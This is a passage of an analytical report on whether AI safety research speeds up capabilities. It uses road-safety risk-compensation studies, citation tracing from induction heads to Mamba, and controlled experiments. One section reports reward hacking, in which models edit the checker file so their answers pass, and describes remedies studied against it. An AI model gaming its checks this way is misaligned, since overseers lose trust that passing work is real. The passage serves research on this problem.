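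A 1 percent increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13 percent and had no statistically significant effect on non-occupant deaths. Belt use also had no significant effect on the number of accidents in 17 states over six years.

The result for non-occupants is imprecise, however. Its standard error implies a 95 percent range from roughly a 3 percent fall to a 2 percent rise in their deaths for a 10 percent increase in belt use. With about 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year, a 2 percent rise would mean 100 more. The same increase in belt use would prevent more than 450 of the roughly 35,000 occupant deaths. The study therefore allows for some risk compensation, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit of belts. One version of the analysis also linked primary enforcement to about 9 percent more non-occupant deaths, but another version did not, and Cohen and Einav could not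 explain the link.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's method, which estimated belt use from drivers in fatal crashes, rather than to risk compensation.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson et al., 2023) reproduced the finding that seatbelt laws reduced occupant deaths by 4 to 6 percent, then added data up to 2019.

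Vrolix describes two experiments that measured driving directly. In one, people drove go-karts faster after putting on a seat belt. In the other, on a 105-kilometre stretch of Dutch motorway, people who normally went without seat belts drove faster when they had to wear one. But Evans cites a test-track study that found no systematic change in speed, and judges from the wider evidence that f for seat belts lies between -0.1 and 0.2.

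### Motor racing

Motor racing removes some of the variation that complicates research on public roads. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main US stock-car racing organisation. *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that their data covered 1972 to 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that he and Nesbit could test how the same drivers responded to safer cars on the same tracks and in the same weather.

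Sobel and Nesbit measured recklessness by counting accidents and cautions (periods when officials slow the race because of danger on the track). Drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but Jayski's *Study* (2007), a summary on a racing news site, reports that total injuries still fell. This is partial offsetting, because the extra accidents cancelled only part of the safety gain.

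In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) used data on individual races to study a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment. They found strong evidence that the rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Spectators and pit crews, like pedestrians in the seat-belt research, get no protection from equipment inside the car.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found even stronger compensation in Formula One. It estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver.

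Racing has its own confounders. A new rule usually applies to every driver at once, so there is no group without the device to compare them with. If officials also change the cars or the racing format that season, those changes could explain a rise in accidents. Trammell's account suggests that race drivers also gain far more from a little extra speed than commuters do, so their response is a poor guide to ordinary driving.

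### Anti-lock brakes

A belt or a head restraint mainly reduces injury. If drivers go faster after getting one, risk compensation is a good explanation, because the device doesn't make the car faster or easier to control. Anti-lock brakes, by contrast, stop the wheels from locking under hard braking, which lets the driver keep steering and usually shortens the stopping distance. A racing driver with no fear of injury would gain nothing from a belt, but could use better brakes to brake later and finish sooner.

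In these terms, Alder's misuse classifier is like a belt and its answer checker is like anti-lock brakes.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) reports the best-known experiment on anti-lock brakes, conducted with taxi drivers in Munich. The experiment tested risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they are willing to accept. If the theory is right, better brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run.

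The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis that were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Observers' ratings of driving style showed clearer differences. Vrolix reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more traffic conflicts, in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also drove faster and more often braked very hard.

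Random assignment rules out the possibility that reckless drivers chose the cars with better brakes, but it does not show whether drivers went faster because they felt safer or because the cars handled better. The four-group design from vaccine research would be hard to use here because drivers can notice better brakes.

Some other evidence from Munich favours risk compensation. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. The greater capability of a car with better brakes would not by itself explain why drivers paid less attention. In another year of records, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, which also suggests that drivers trusted the brakes too much.

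The evidence is less clear on how much of the safety gain the drivers offset. An earlier German analysis had predicted that anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. Evans notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause in Munich were less severe than those they prevented, so total harm probably fell by less than expected. However, Vrolix reports no difference in severity in the further year of records.

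Other studies disagree about whether drivers respond at all. Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, studied taxi drivers in Oslo. Vrolix reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate faster or press the brake pedal harder in real-world conditions. A companion NHTSA study also found no effect on the speeds of passing cars, and concluded that riskier driving could not explain an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes.

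Crash statistics can also mislead when a device changes how a car moves. In US data that Vrolix reviews, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stop more sharply than the cars following them. TRL, a British transport research organisation, suggests that many older drivers may not get the full benefit of the brakes, which could also explain disappointing results.

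In an experiment that Evans describes, researchers changed how quickly a stationary car could accelerate and asked drivers to judge the last safe moment to cross in front of an oncoming car. The faster setting gave each driver an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin. Drivers accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three-quarters of the improvement. This result does not show whether they had become more tolerant of danger, because better acceleration makes a shorter gap worth taking.

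### Drivers who chose safer cars

When people choose whether to buy a car safety device, the effect of who buys it can hide its effect on how they drive (Hoy, 2023). The bias can run in either direction. Evans reports German insurance data in which cars with anti-lock brakes had higher crash rates, perhaps because riskier drivers bought them. In Washington State, by contrast, safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the brakes.

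In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 Washington drivers from 1992 to 1996, using a survey and official accident records. During that time, 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. After accounting for who chose the devices, the researchers found that neither device significantly affected collisions or injuries. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce injuries by 20 percent and deaths by up to 40 percent, so the researchers suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

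They had no data on speed, however. In their model, an airbag changes the probability of an accident of a given severity by

direct effect + (change in speed × effect of speed on that probability)

Because the researchers didn't measure speed, they could estimate only the total effect of airbags. A total effect near zero could mean that airbags worked but drivers offset the benefit by driving less safely, or that airbags made little difference. The sample was too small to settle the question, since only 16 accidents involved evident injury or worse, while 614 damaged only property.

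The collision result also fits poorly with their explanation. Airbags can reduce injuries but don't prevent collisions, so if people with airbags drove more dangerously, they should have had more collisions. The study found no significant increase.

Insurance data on airbags fit the theory better. Vrolix describes a study of 21 car models in which a driver's airbag became standard. Collision claims rose relative to other cars for 18 of them, and injury claims rose for 16. Since an airbag cannot cause most collisions, the rise suggests either riskier driving or a change in who bought the cars.

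### What AI labs have instead of road data

These studies do not provide a rate of compensation that could apply to AI labs. The estimates range from almost none for seat belts to full offsetting in Formula One, and they differ even for the same device. The method does carry over, but it depended on having many drivers, devices introduced at different times, direct observation of behaviour, and a count of crashes and deaths.

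Winston and colleagues had more than a thousand people to compare and still had too few serious accidents. A study of AI labs would have a far smaller sample, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Studying many decisions at each lab would be a poor substitute, because the same managers make them under the same commercial pressure. Ten decisions at one lab therefore provide much less evidence than one decision at each of ten labs.

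Labs introduce safeguards at different times, which partly substitutes for the staggered adoption of state laws, but they choose the dates themselves. A state's legislative calendar had little to do with how dangerous its roads were, whereas Alder may finish its classifier in March because it wants to launch a model in April. Dates set by outsiders, such as the publication of an audit or a refutation, are more useful. Safeguards added to an unchanged model also help, because the model's capability stays fixed.

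Internal records are a workable substitute for direct observation if researchers can access them. A lab's equivalents of driving speed are how much danger it accepts, how long it tests a model and which launches it postpones. Outsiders see little of this, but a good record of a decision could be more informative than a roadside speed measurement because it may include the managers' reasons.

Outcomes are the hardest part of the road studies to reproduce for AI labs. Road researchers can count tens of thousands of deaths a year, while the AI disasters that people worry about most have not happened. Labs can count smaller incidents and test models for dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how closely either measure tracks the chance of a catastrophe.

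One method from the road studies can be applied to AI labs without waiting for a disaster. Pedestrian deaths were useful evidence because seat belts could not affect them directly, and an AI safeguard also leaves some dangers unaffected. Alder's classifier blocks requests about pathogens but does not stop the new model from helping with cyberattacks. If tests show that the new model is much better at hacking than the old one, and Alder would not have released it without the classifier, then the added hacking risk offsets some of the classifier's safety benefit.

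## What can citations show about the reuse of safety research?

Technique reuse leaves traces in citations, because researchers who build on a published method usually cite the paper that introduced it. If safety research makes AI more capable, some papers about building better models should cite safety papers, and a few of those citations should lead to systems that people use. Anyone can follow these citations without a lab's cooperation. But most citations don't mean that the cited work was used, so a raw count is weak evidence.

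### Tracing a method from paper to product

A tracing study starts with a list of safety papers. Researchers should set the rule for choosing papers before they look at how each one was later used. Otherwise they will tend to pick papers already known for helping capabilities, and will overstate how often safety research does so.

One possible rule is to count the papers that a database search returns as safety research. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for topics such as value alignment, reward hacking and interpretability, and adjusted the search terms until about 90 percent of the results were relevant. Other researchers can repeat such a search, but it brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning, and decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords. Juric and colleagues also warn that much safety work appears only in preprints and blogs, and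 that some organisations withhold theirs for security reasons.

A 2026 study instead took its list of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from three annual reviews of the field. This comes closer to what safety researchers mean by safety research, but it relies on the reviewers' judgement and still misses unpublished work at labs. The rule for what to include can decide the result, since people disagree about whether influential methods such as training on human feedback count as safety research.

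The next step is to collect every paper that cites the chosen ones and classify each citation. Suppose Alder publishes its answer checker. One paper mentions it in a list of related work, which is a background citation. Another tests a rival checker against it, which is a comparison. A third uses the checker to train a better coding model, which is technique reuse. A fourth doesn't use the checker but bases a new training method on Alder's finding about which errors models make most often. This is also technique reuse, because the definition includes findings, but it is much harder to distinguish from a background citation.

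Researchers then check whether the method reached a working system. They can read technical reports and published code, and they can inspect a model's structure directly if its developer has released the weights. The table uses invented numbers to show how 1,000 citations might shrink to a few.

| Stage | Citations left |
|---|---|
| All citations of the chosen safety papers | 1,000 |
| The citing paper uses a method or finding | 120 |
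| The aim is a more capable, cheaper or more useful model | 40 |
| The improvement holds up against a well-tuned alternative | 15 |
| A developer includes it in a released system | 5 |
| That system is a frontier model | 2 |

A single method that every lab adopts could matter more than hundreds of minor ones, so even two in 1,000 may not be negligible. The study therefore also needs experiments to estimate how much each surviving method improved the system's capabilities.

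It also needs a comparison group. For each safety paper, researchers could choose a non-safety paper from the same year, on a similar subject and from a similar kind of organisation, then follow its citations in the same way. If 1,000 citations of the non-safety papers led to 20 uses in frontier models, compared with two for the safety papers, safety research would be much less useful to AI developers than ordinary research, and a researcher who moved into safety would probably be slowing capabilities down. If they led to only four, the difference could easily be luck.

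### Classifying citations on a large scale

The study of 521 contributions shows how a language model could do much of the work of reading thousands of citations. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to score each contribution from 1 to 4 against written criteria. But it measured how far safety research depends on capable models, which is the reverse of technique reuse, where capable models depend on safety research.

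The model could score 477 of the contributions. For 307 of them, the main result needed either no AI model or only models well behind the frontier. Another 157 benefited from stronger models but didn't strictly need them, and only 13 depended on frontier models. These figures are compatible with any amount of technique reuse, because a safety method developed on a small, old model could still improve the next frontier model.

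The study's checks are a useful guide for citation research. Its author reran the classification on 100 contributions with criteria slanted in each direction, and the share that depended on frontier models never exceeded 5 percent. The author also labelled ten contributions by hand. The model's labels matched on five, and all the mismatches were between work that stronger models extended and work that they materially improved. A study of technique reuse would probably have similar trouble separating papers that a safety finding guided from papers that only mention it.

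When a category is rare, the classifier's false positives can also outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 citations record use in a frontier model, and that the classifier finds both but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will flag about 12 citations, and about 10 of them will be mistakes. People would have to check every positive result by hand, along with a sample of the negatives.

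### Induction heads and the search for cheaper models

The best-documented case of possible technique reuse began with mechanistic interpretability research at Anthropic. This field tries to identify the computations a language model performs, partly so that developers can detect dangerous behaviour.

Most language models are Transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). Components called attention heads compare each token with the earlier ones and copy information from those that matter. Suppose a story mentions Captain Orlova, and the word "Captain" appears again a page later. A head in an early layer has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Orlova" carries a record of "Captain". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to find "Orlova" and makes it a likely next word.

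Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads may explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without further training. Part of their evidence was that the heads form at the same point in training that in-context learning suddenly improves.

Other researchers were then trying to replace attention, because it needs about four times as many comparisons when a text is twice as long. State space models process one token at a time and update a summary of fixed size, so the computation they need grows roughly in line with the length of the text. But in 2022 they were clearly worse than Transformers at modelling language.

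Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests to find out why. In the induction head test, a model reads a string of symbols that contains a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall which symbol followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number paired with a given letter. Attention scored 100 percent on both. On the induction head test, where guessing would score 5 percent, two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 percent.

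Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably recall what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores the most recent tokens, another keeps selected information for the rest of the text, and multiplications between the parts compare tokens. H3 scored 100 percent on the induction head test and 99.8 percent on associative recall.

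H3 also predicted ordinary text better than the two older state space models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), H3 had a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of the two older models and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the Transformer, at 19.6.

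Another result from the same experiment makes the tests look less important. The older model that scored 7 percent on the induction head test reached a perplexity of 19.8 when the researchers also gave it two attention layers. The new design therefore improved perplexity by 3 points by itself but by only 0.2 points in a hybrid, and large developers later built hybrids.

Two more architectures followed within a year. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalised H3 and matched a 335-million-parameter Transformer with 20 percent less computation. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made what a state space model keeps or discards depend on the current token. A Mamba model of about 3 billion parameters performed as well as Transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size.

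### What the credits actually claim

The credits in these papers vary in wording and support a more limited claim than some safety researchers made. Those researchers took the papers as the first concrete evidence that interpretability had helped AI capabilities.

Fu and colleagues say their tests are tasks that others had proposed as "a mechanistic basis for in-context learning", citing Anthropic's paper. They write that the tests motivated the H3 layer. But they use the word "inspired" for earlier state space models and linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation. They cite a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues for associative recall. Anthropic's work thus helped them choose what to test, but most parts of the layer came from elsewhere.

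The Hyena paper gives stronger credit. Poli and colleagues call their tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cite four papers, two of them from Anthropic. They used the tests to identify three properties of attention that a replacement should share, such as letting any token influence any later one, and they write that these findings guided Hyena's design.

Gu and Dao say intuition from two tests led them to their selection mechanism. One test uses induction heads, for which they cite Anthropic. The other, selective copying, adapts an older copying test unrelated to interpretability.

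The approach later became a general method for designing architectures. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) presents six small tests that take minutes to run, and describes them as inspired by progress in understanding how Transformers and other models work inside. One draws directly on findings from mechanistic interpretability. To search for better designs with less computation, the researchers used the tests to shortlist candidates, then trained more than 500 language models to see whether the results held at larger sizes. Scores on the small tests tracked performance at scale, and the best new designs had up to 20 percent lower perplexity than leading alternatives for the same computation.

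As a field grows, papers may also credit a technique to later work that used it. *Geometric SSM* (2025) attributes the induction head test to the H3 and Mamba papers, and cites Anthropic only for the underlying mechanism. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) still uses a version of the test. A later paper that adopts the test might cite only Mamba, so a study that collects direct citations of Anthropic's paper would miss it. Following citations of citations would find it, but after a few steps the search would include most machine learning papers.

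Gu and Dao's account of what helped them may also be incomplete. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of several architectures to see how each solves associative recall. They found that Mamba links the two items in each pair through its short convolutions, small filters that mix a token with the few before it, and that it could not learn the task without them. The selection mechanism, which Gu and Dao attribute to the tests, handles only the retrieval.

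Fu and colleagues added a similar component to H3 so that the layer could retain recent tokens, and Mamba's design draws on H3's. Anthropic's finding may therefore have helped Mamba partly through H3. The credit in the Mamba paper does not cover this possible indirect influence.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Sceptics reply that researchers would have made these advances without Anthropic. Small tests of memory are much older than induction heads. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces work on associative recall back to 1969. People were already improving state space models before 2022, and had good commercial and scientific reasons to continue. Gu and Dao used a simple task named after induction, not Anthropic's method of measuring it.

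These are good reasons to doubt that the work was indispensable, but it may still have made a difference. The old test was available to everyone, but designers still needed a reason to choose it over many others. Arora and colleagues write that earlier work, including Anthropic's, had argued that recall predicts how well a model learns from its context, and that designers adopted the test "as a result". If so, Anthropic's contribution was to show which of many existing tests mattered. That might have saved the field a few months, but no evidence establishes exactly how much time.

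High scores on the test were also misleading. H3 and Hyena had near-perfect scores, yet Arora and colleagues found that poor recall explained 82 percent of the remaining gap between such models and Transformers on real text. A Transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a Hyena model 20 times its size. The earlier tests had required only one act of recall per text and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols, while real text requires many, from a large vocabulary. An estimate of how much the borrowed idea sped up progress should subtract any time designers lost by relying on a test that was too easy.

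Sceptics also argued in 2023 that none of these architectures had contributed to a leading model. This was fair at the time but is now partly out of date.

Some large commercial models now use Mamba layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 combines many layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, with a few attention layers, and IBM's *Hybrid thinking* reports memory savings of up to 70 percent. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention that generates text up to about six times as fast as comparable models. Mamba is only one of several techniques behind that speed. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* places the model among the best from US developers, but below the top tier in performance.

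Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, came closer to the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that on its release in July 2026, the model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. It is also a hybrid, in which some layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

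The connection to Anthropic's research is weaker here. *You Could Have Come Up With Kimi Delta Attention* (Dborin, 2026) derives the method from linear attention through the intermediate designs DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, without using induction heads. Linear attention is older than the induction heads paper and was one of the sources of H3. However, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) presented Gated DeltaNet as an improvement on Mamba-2. Kimi K3 may draw on the same line of work, but a careful coder would not record it as a use of safety research without better evidence.

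All these models still use attention, and the leading closed labs publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to know whether they use similar layers. The case supports a modest form of technique reuse that doesn't depend on anyone feeling safer. A finding from safety-motivated research influenced the choice of tests, the tests influenced Mamba, and Mamba layers now make some large models cheaper to run.

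### How well citations track influence

Studies in other fields have checked citations against what the people involved remember. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty (2000), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, surveyed inventors about earlier patents their own patents cited, and included similar uncited patents as a placebo. Inventors reported learning more from the cited patents, so citations carry some information. But around half of the citations did not correspond to any apparent flow of knowledge. Lawyers and patent examiners add many of them, sometimes without the inventor having seen the earlier patent.

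Academic authors choose their own references, yet the results are similar. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, asked more than 9,000 researchers about some 17,000 references in their papers. The researchers said that about 54 percent of the references had little or no influence on them. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. A citation of a famous paper is therefore somewhat better evidence of influence than a citation of an obscure one, although authors may also remember famous papers more readily.

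Counting citations can therefore overstate influence, but it can also understate it. *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2013) compared companies' patent citations with a survey of their research managers. The citations captured knowledge that companies had taken from published sources, but missed much of what arrived through private channels such as research contracts. They also missed knowledge used in the companies' own basic research. The patents' references to scientific papers were a better measure than their references to other patents.

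Private channels matter even more at AI labs. If Alder's safety team develops the answer checker, the training team can start using it without anyone writing or citing a paper. Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs. Labs that employ safety researchers are best placed to reuse safety techniques, but their reuse is the least likely to appear in citation records.

### Why the evidence is one-sided

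A documented use of a safety method in a better model is strong evidence of technique reuse, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it unless labs disclose most of their reuse. Suppose that a lab that reuses a safety method discloses this publicly 10 percent of the time, and that a tracing study wrongly reports reuse in 0.5 percent of cases where there was none. Finding a documented use then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of technique reuse. Finding none has a ratio of only 1.1 against it, because that result is almost as likely with reuse as without it. If labs disclosed 80 percent of such uses, finding none would have a ratio of about 5 against technique reuse.

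The presence or absence of ordinary citations is almost no evidence about risk compensation, because citations record what researchers read, not how much danger a lab's managers were willing to accept. Academics who build better classifiers might cite Alder's misuse classifier 500 times while every lab releases its models on schedule. If Alder never published the classifier, it might get no citations, yet Alder's managers might still release a model five months early because they have it.

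Citation research can find many cases of technique reuse and hardly any of risk compensation even if risk compensation does more to speed up AI development, so this difference is not evidence that technique reuse is the more common route.

### Citations in system cards

A similar study could look for risk compensation by using system cards instead of research papers. When a lab explains why it considers a model safe enough to release, it may cite the research behind its tests and safeguards. Researchers could record whether each citation describes how the lab ran a test, identifies the source of a safeguard, or supports the lab's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The last kind is the most relevant to risk compensation.

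Suppose Alder cites the classifier paper in the system card for its new model and concludes that the model is safe to sell with the classifier in place. This fits risk compensation, but Alder's safety framework requires a strong safeguard for any such model, so Alder would probably cite the paper even if the classifier had not brought the release forward. If the probability of the citation is 0.9 when the classifier brought the release forward and 0.7 when it did not, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

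Comparing documents over time would give better evidence. Alder might have announced a year earlier that it was holding the model back because it had no reliable way to block requests about pathogens. If the later system card cites the classifier as the solution, the two documents together suggest that a safety constraint was delaying the release and that the research removed it. Such a pair of documents might have a probability of 0.3 if the classifier brought the release forward and 0.05 if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

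Labs write system cards for the public, usually after deciding to release a model, so a citation may justify a decision that managers made for other reasons. The cards also cannot show whether the release offset any of the safety gain. But researchers could use them to list specific safety results and releases to investigate. If one document cites a result as grounds for release and another describes it as part of the training method, researchers should examine that model for both risk compensation and technique reuse.

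## Can experiments show whether a safety technique also improves capability?

Researchers can test whether a safety technique also improves capability by training or running the same model with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and measuring safety and general performance separately. The difference in general performance is the technique's capability effect. Citations can show that a lab used the technique to train a model, but not whether it made the model more capable.

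Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, urged safety researchers to report how a method affects both safety and general capability. A method can raise a safety score by improving safety specifically or by making the model more capable overall, which often raises safety scores too. Researchers who measure only safety cannot tell which of these happened.

### Making the comparison fair

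Unequal computing power can easily distort the comparison. Suppose Alder's next model solves 50 percent of a set of coding tasks when trained without the answer checker, and 54 percent when trained with it. Running the checker on millions of practice answers takes extra computing power. When the team uses that extra power for more ordinary training instead, the model solves 53 percent. The checker itself therefore adds 1 percentage point, not 4. Two training runs with the same recipe can also differ by a point through chance, so the team would need several runs of each kind to be confident that the checker has any effect.

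*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports such a comparison for AI agents that operate a computer. The researchers trained a model on demonstrations of ordinary tasks, then repeated the training with safety examples mixed in, for the same number of steps. OSWorld measures how many tasks the agent completes, and OS-BLIND measures how often it avoids an attack.

| Training examples | OSWorld | OS-BLIND |
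|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Ordinary tasks and handling risks | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary tasks, handling risks and refusing | 49.72% | 66.30% |

The full set of safety examples made the agent much safer and hardly changed its performance on ordinary tasks. The gain was 0.7 points, or two or three of the few hundred tasks in OSWorld. But the examples of handling risks seem to have raised performance by about 4 points, while the refusals seem to have lowered it by nearly as much. A lab that cared only about capability could use the risk-handling examples and leave out the refusals. An experiment that tests only the whole package can therefore miss a component worth reusing.

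The result may also change with later training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes adding safety data midway through a model's training, before the stages that turn it into an assistant. The researchers tested the models again after those stages, and the ones trained on the safety data scored higher on both safety and usefulness. Some of these tests used Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 700 times as many, and a gain at one size may not appear at the other.

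The same safety technique can reduce capability in one kind of model and improve it in another. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs altered to fool it. It makes image classifiers more robust, but also less accurate on normal images and considerably more expensive to train. Yet other researchers found that a form of it improved the overall performance of language models.

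### Methods against reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in training without doing the task, for example by rewriting the test that checks its code. It is a safety problem because the model learns to cheat. It can also waste training, so fixing it might improve capability.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test in which it is easy to separate passing a check from solving the problem. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that checks its answer. Training rewards the model for passing the check. The researchers separately measure whether the arithmetic is right and never use that result in training.

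Researchers first trained models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2 percent of which showed cheating. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating 96 percent of the time. As cheating increased, success at the real task levelled off in some models and fell in others.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests a remedy that weakens what a model learns from answers that exploit a shortcut. When the training tasks allowed cheating, the remedy substantially reduced cheating and restored coding performance. When the tasks did not allow cheating, the differences in coding performance were no larger than sampling error.

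Which result matters depends on the baseline. In the first setting, the baseline is a model whose training has gone wrong. An engineer with no interest in safety would also want to fix that, perhaps by repairing the faulty tests. If the repair restores the same performance with the same resources, the safety method adds nothing to capability. But labs do face this problem. Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of the same kind of tampering in real training systems. A lab that can't find all its faulty tests might gain a lot from the method.

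The result also depends on the choice of model. When Khalifa and colleagues used reinforcement learning without first training on the contaminated examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task, so a remedy would have had little performance to restore. Even after training on the contaminated examples, one model with 8 billion parameters almost never cheated.

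Another approach adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its training. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that this significantly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of capability. That makes the method attractive as a safeguard, but it doesn't show a capability gain that would give a lab reason to use the method for capability alone.

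### Safe completions and helpfulness

OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 is a prominent example of a technique that reportedly improved safety and helpfulness together. Earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a replacement that judges the answer instead. During training, each answer to a safety-related request gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the model's reward is

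reward = helpfulness × safety

The model gets no reward for a clearly dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for a bare refusal, because it is unhelpful. It gets the most reward by giving as much help as it safely can, such as general information without the dangerous details.

To test safe-completion training, OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, one with that method and one with refusal training. Both had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other training. Human reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts chosen to test how the models handle illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal model in 30 percent,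 and the rest were ties.

The safe-completion model was clearly more useful for these prompts, but that does not mean it was more capable. OpenAI also had an automated grader score the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. A flat refusal scored 1, safety advice scored 2, and a suitable alternative could score 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by declining more constructively, without knowing more or reasoning better. The biggest gain, of more than a point, was on malicious prompts, where the model was not supposed to do what the user asked. The paper's main text reports no tests of general skills such as mathematics or coding, which would be needed to measure any effect on capability.

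Technique reuse includes making models more useful, which matters commercially even if the model is no more capable. If customers leave because a model refuses harmless questions, safe completions could bring them back. But a study that counts this as higher capability would overstate how much safety research helps labs build stronger models, so it should record usefulness and capability separately.

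OpenAI's public summary of the work, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, emphasises a different comparison, between GPT-5 and the older o3. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers and 85 percent of o3's as safe, and preferred GPT-5 for helpfulness by 56 percent to 32. These models also differ in architecture, training data and overall capability. OpenAI had also revised its content rules to let models give general information in some cases where they previously had to refuse. The comparison shows that the newer product did better, but only the controlled pair isolates the effect of the new training.

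### Comparing different models instead

Experiments that compare models with and without a safety technique are expensive, and for most techniques nobody has published one. A cheaper approach is to check whether, among existing models, the more capable ones also get better safety scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

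They built a capability score from 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language. They put the benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and -100 percent means they are reversed. The table shows some of their results. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer model.

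| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | -66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | -87.5% |

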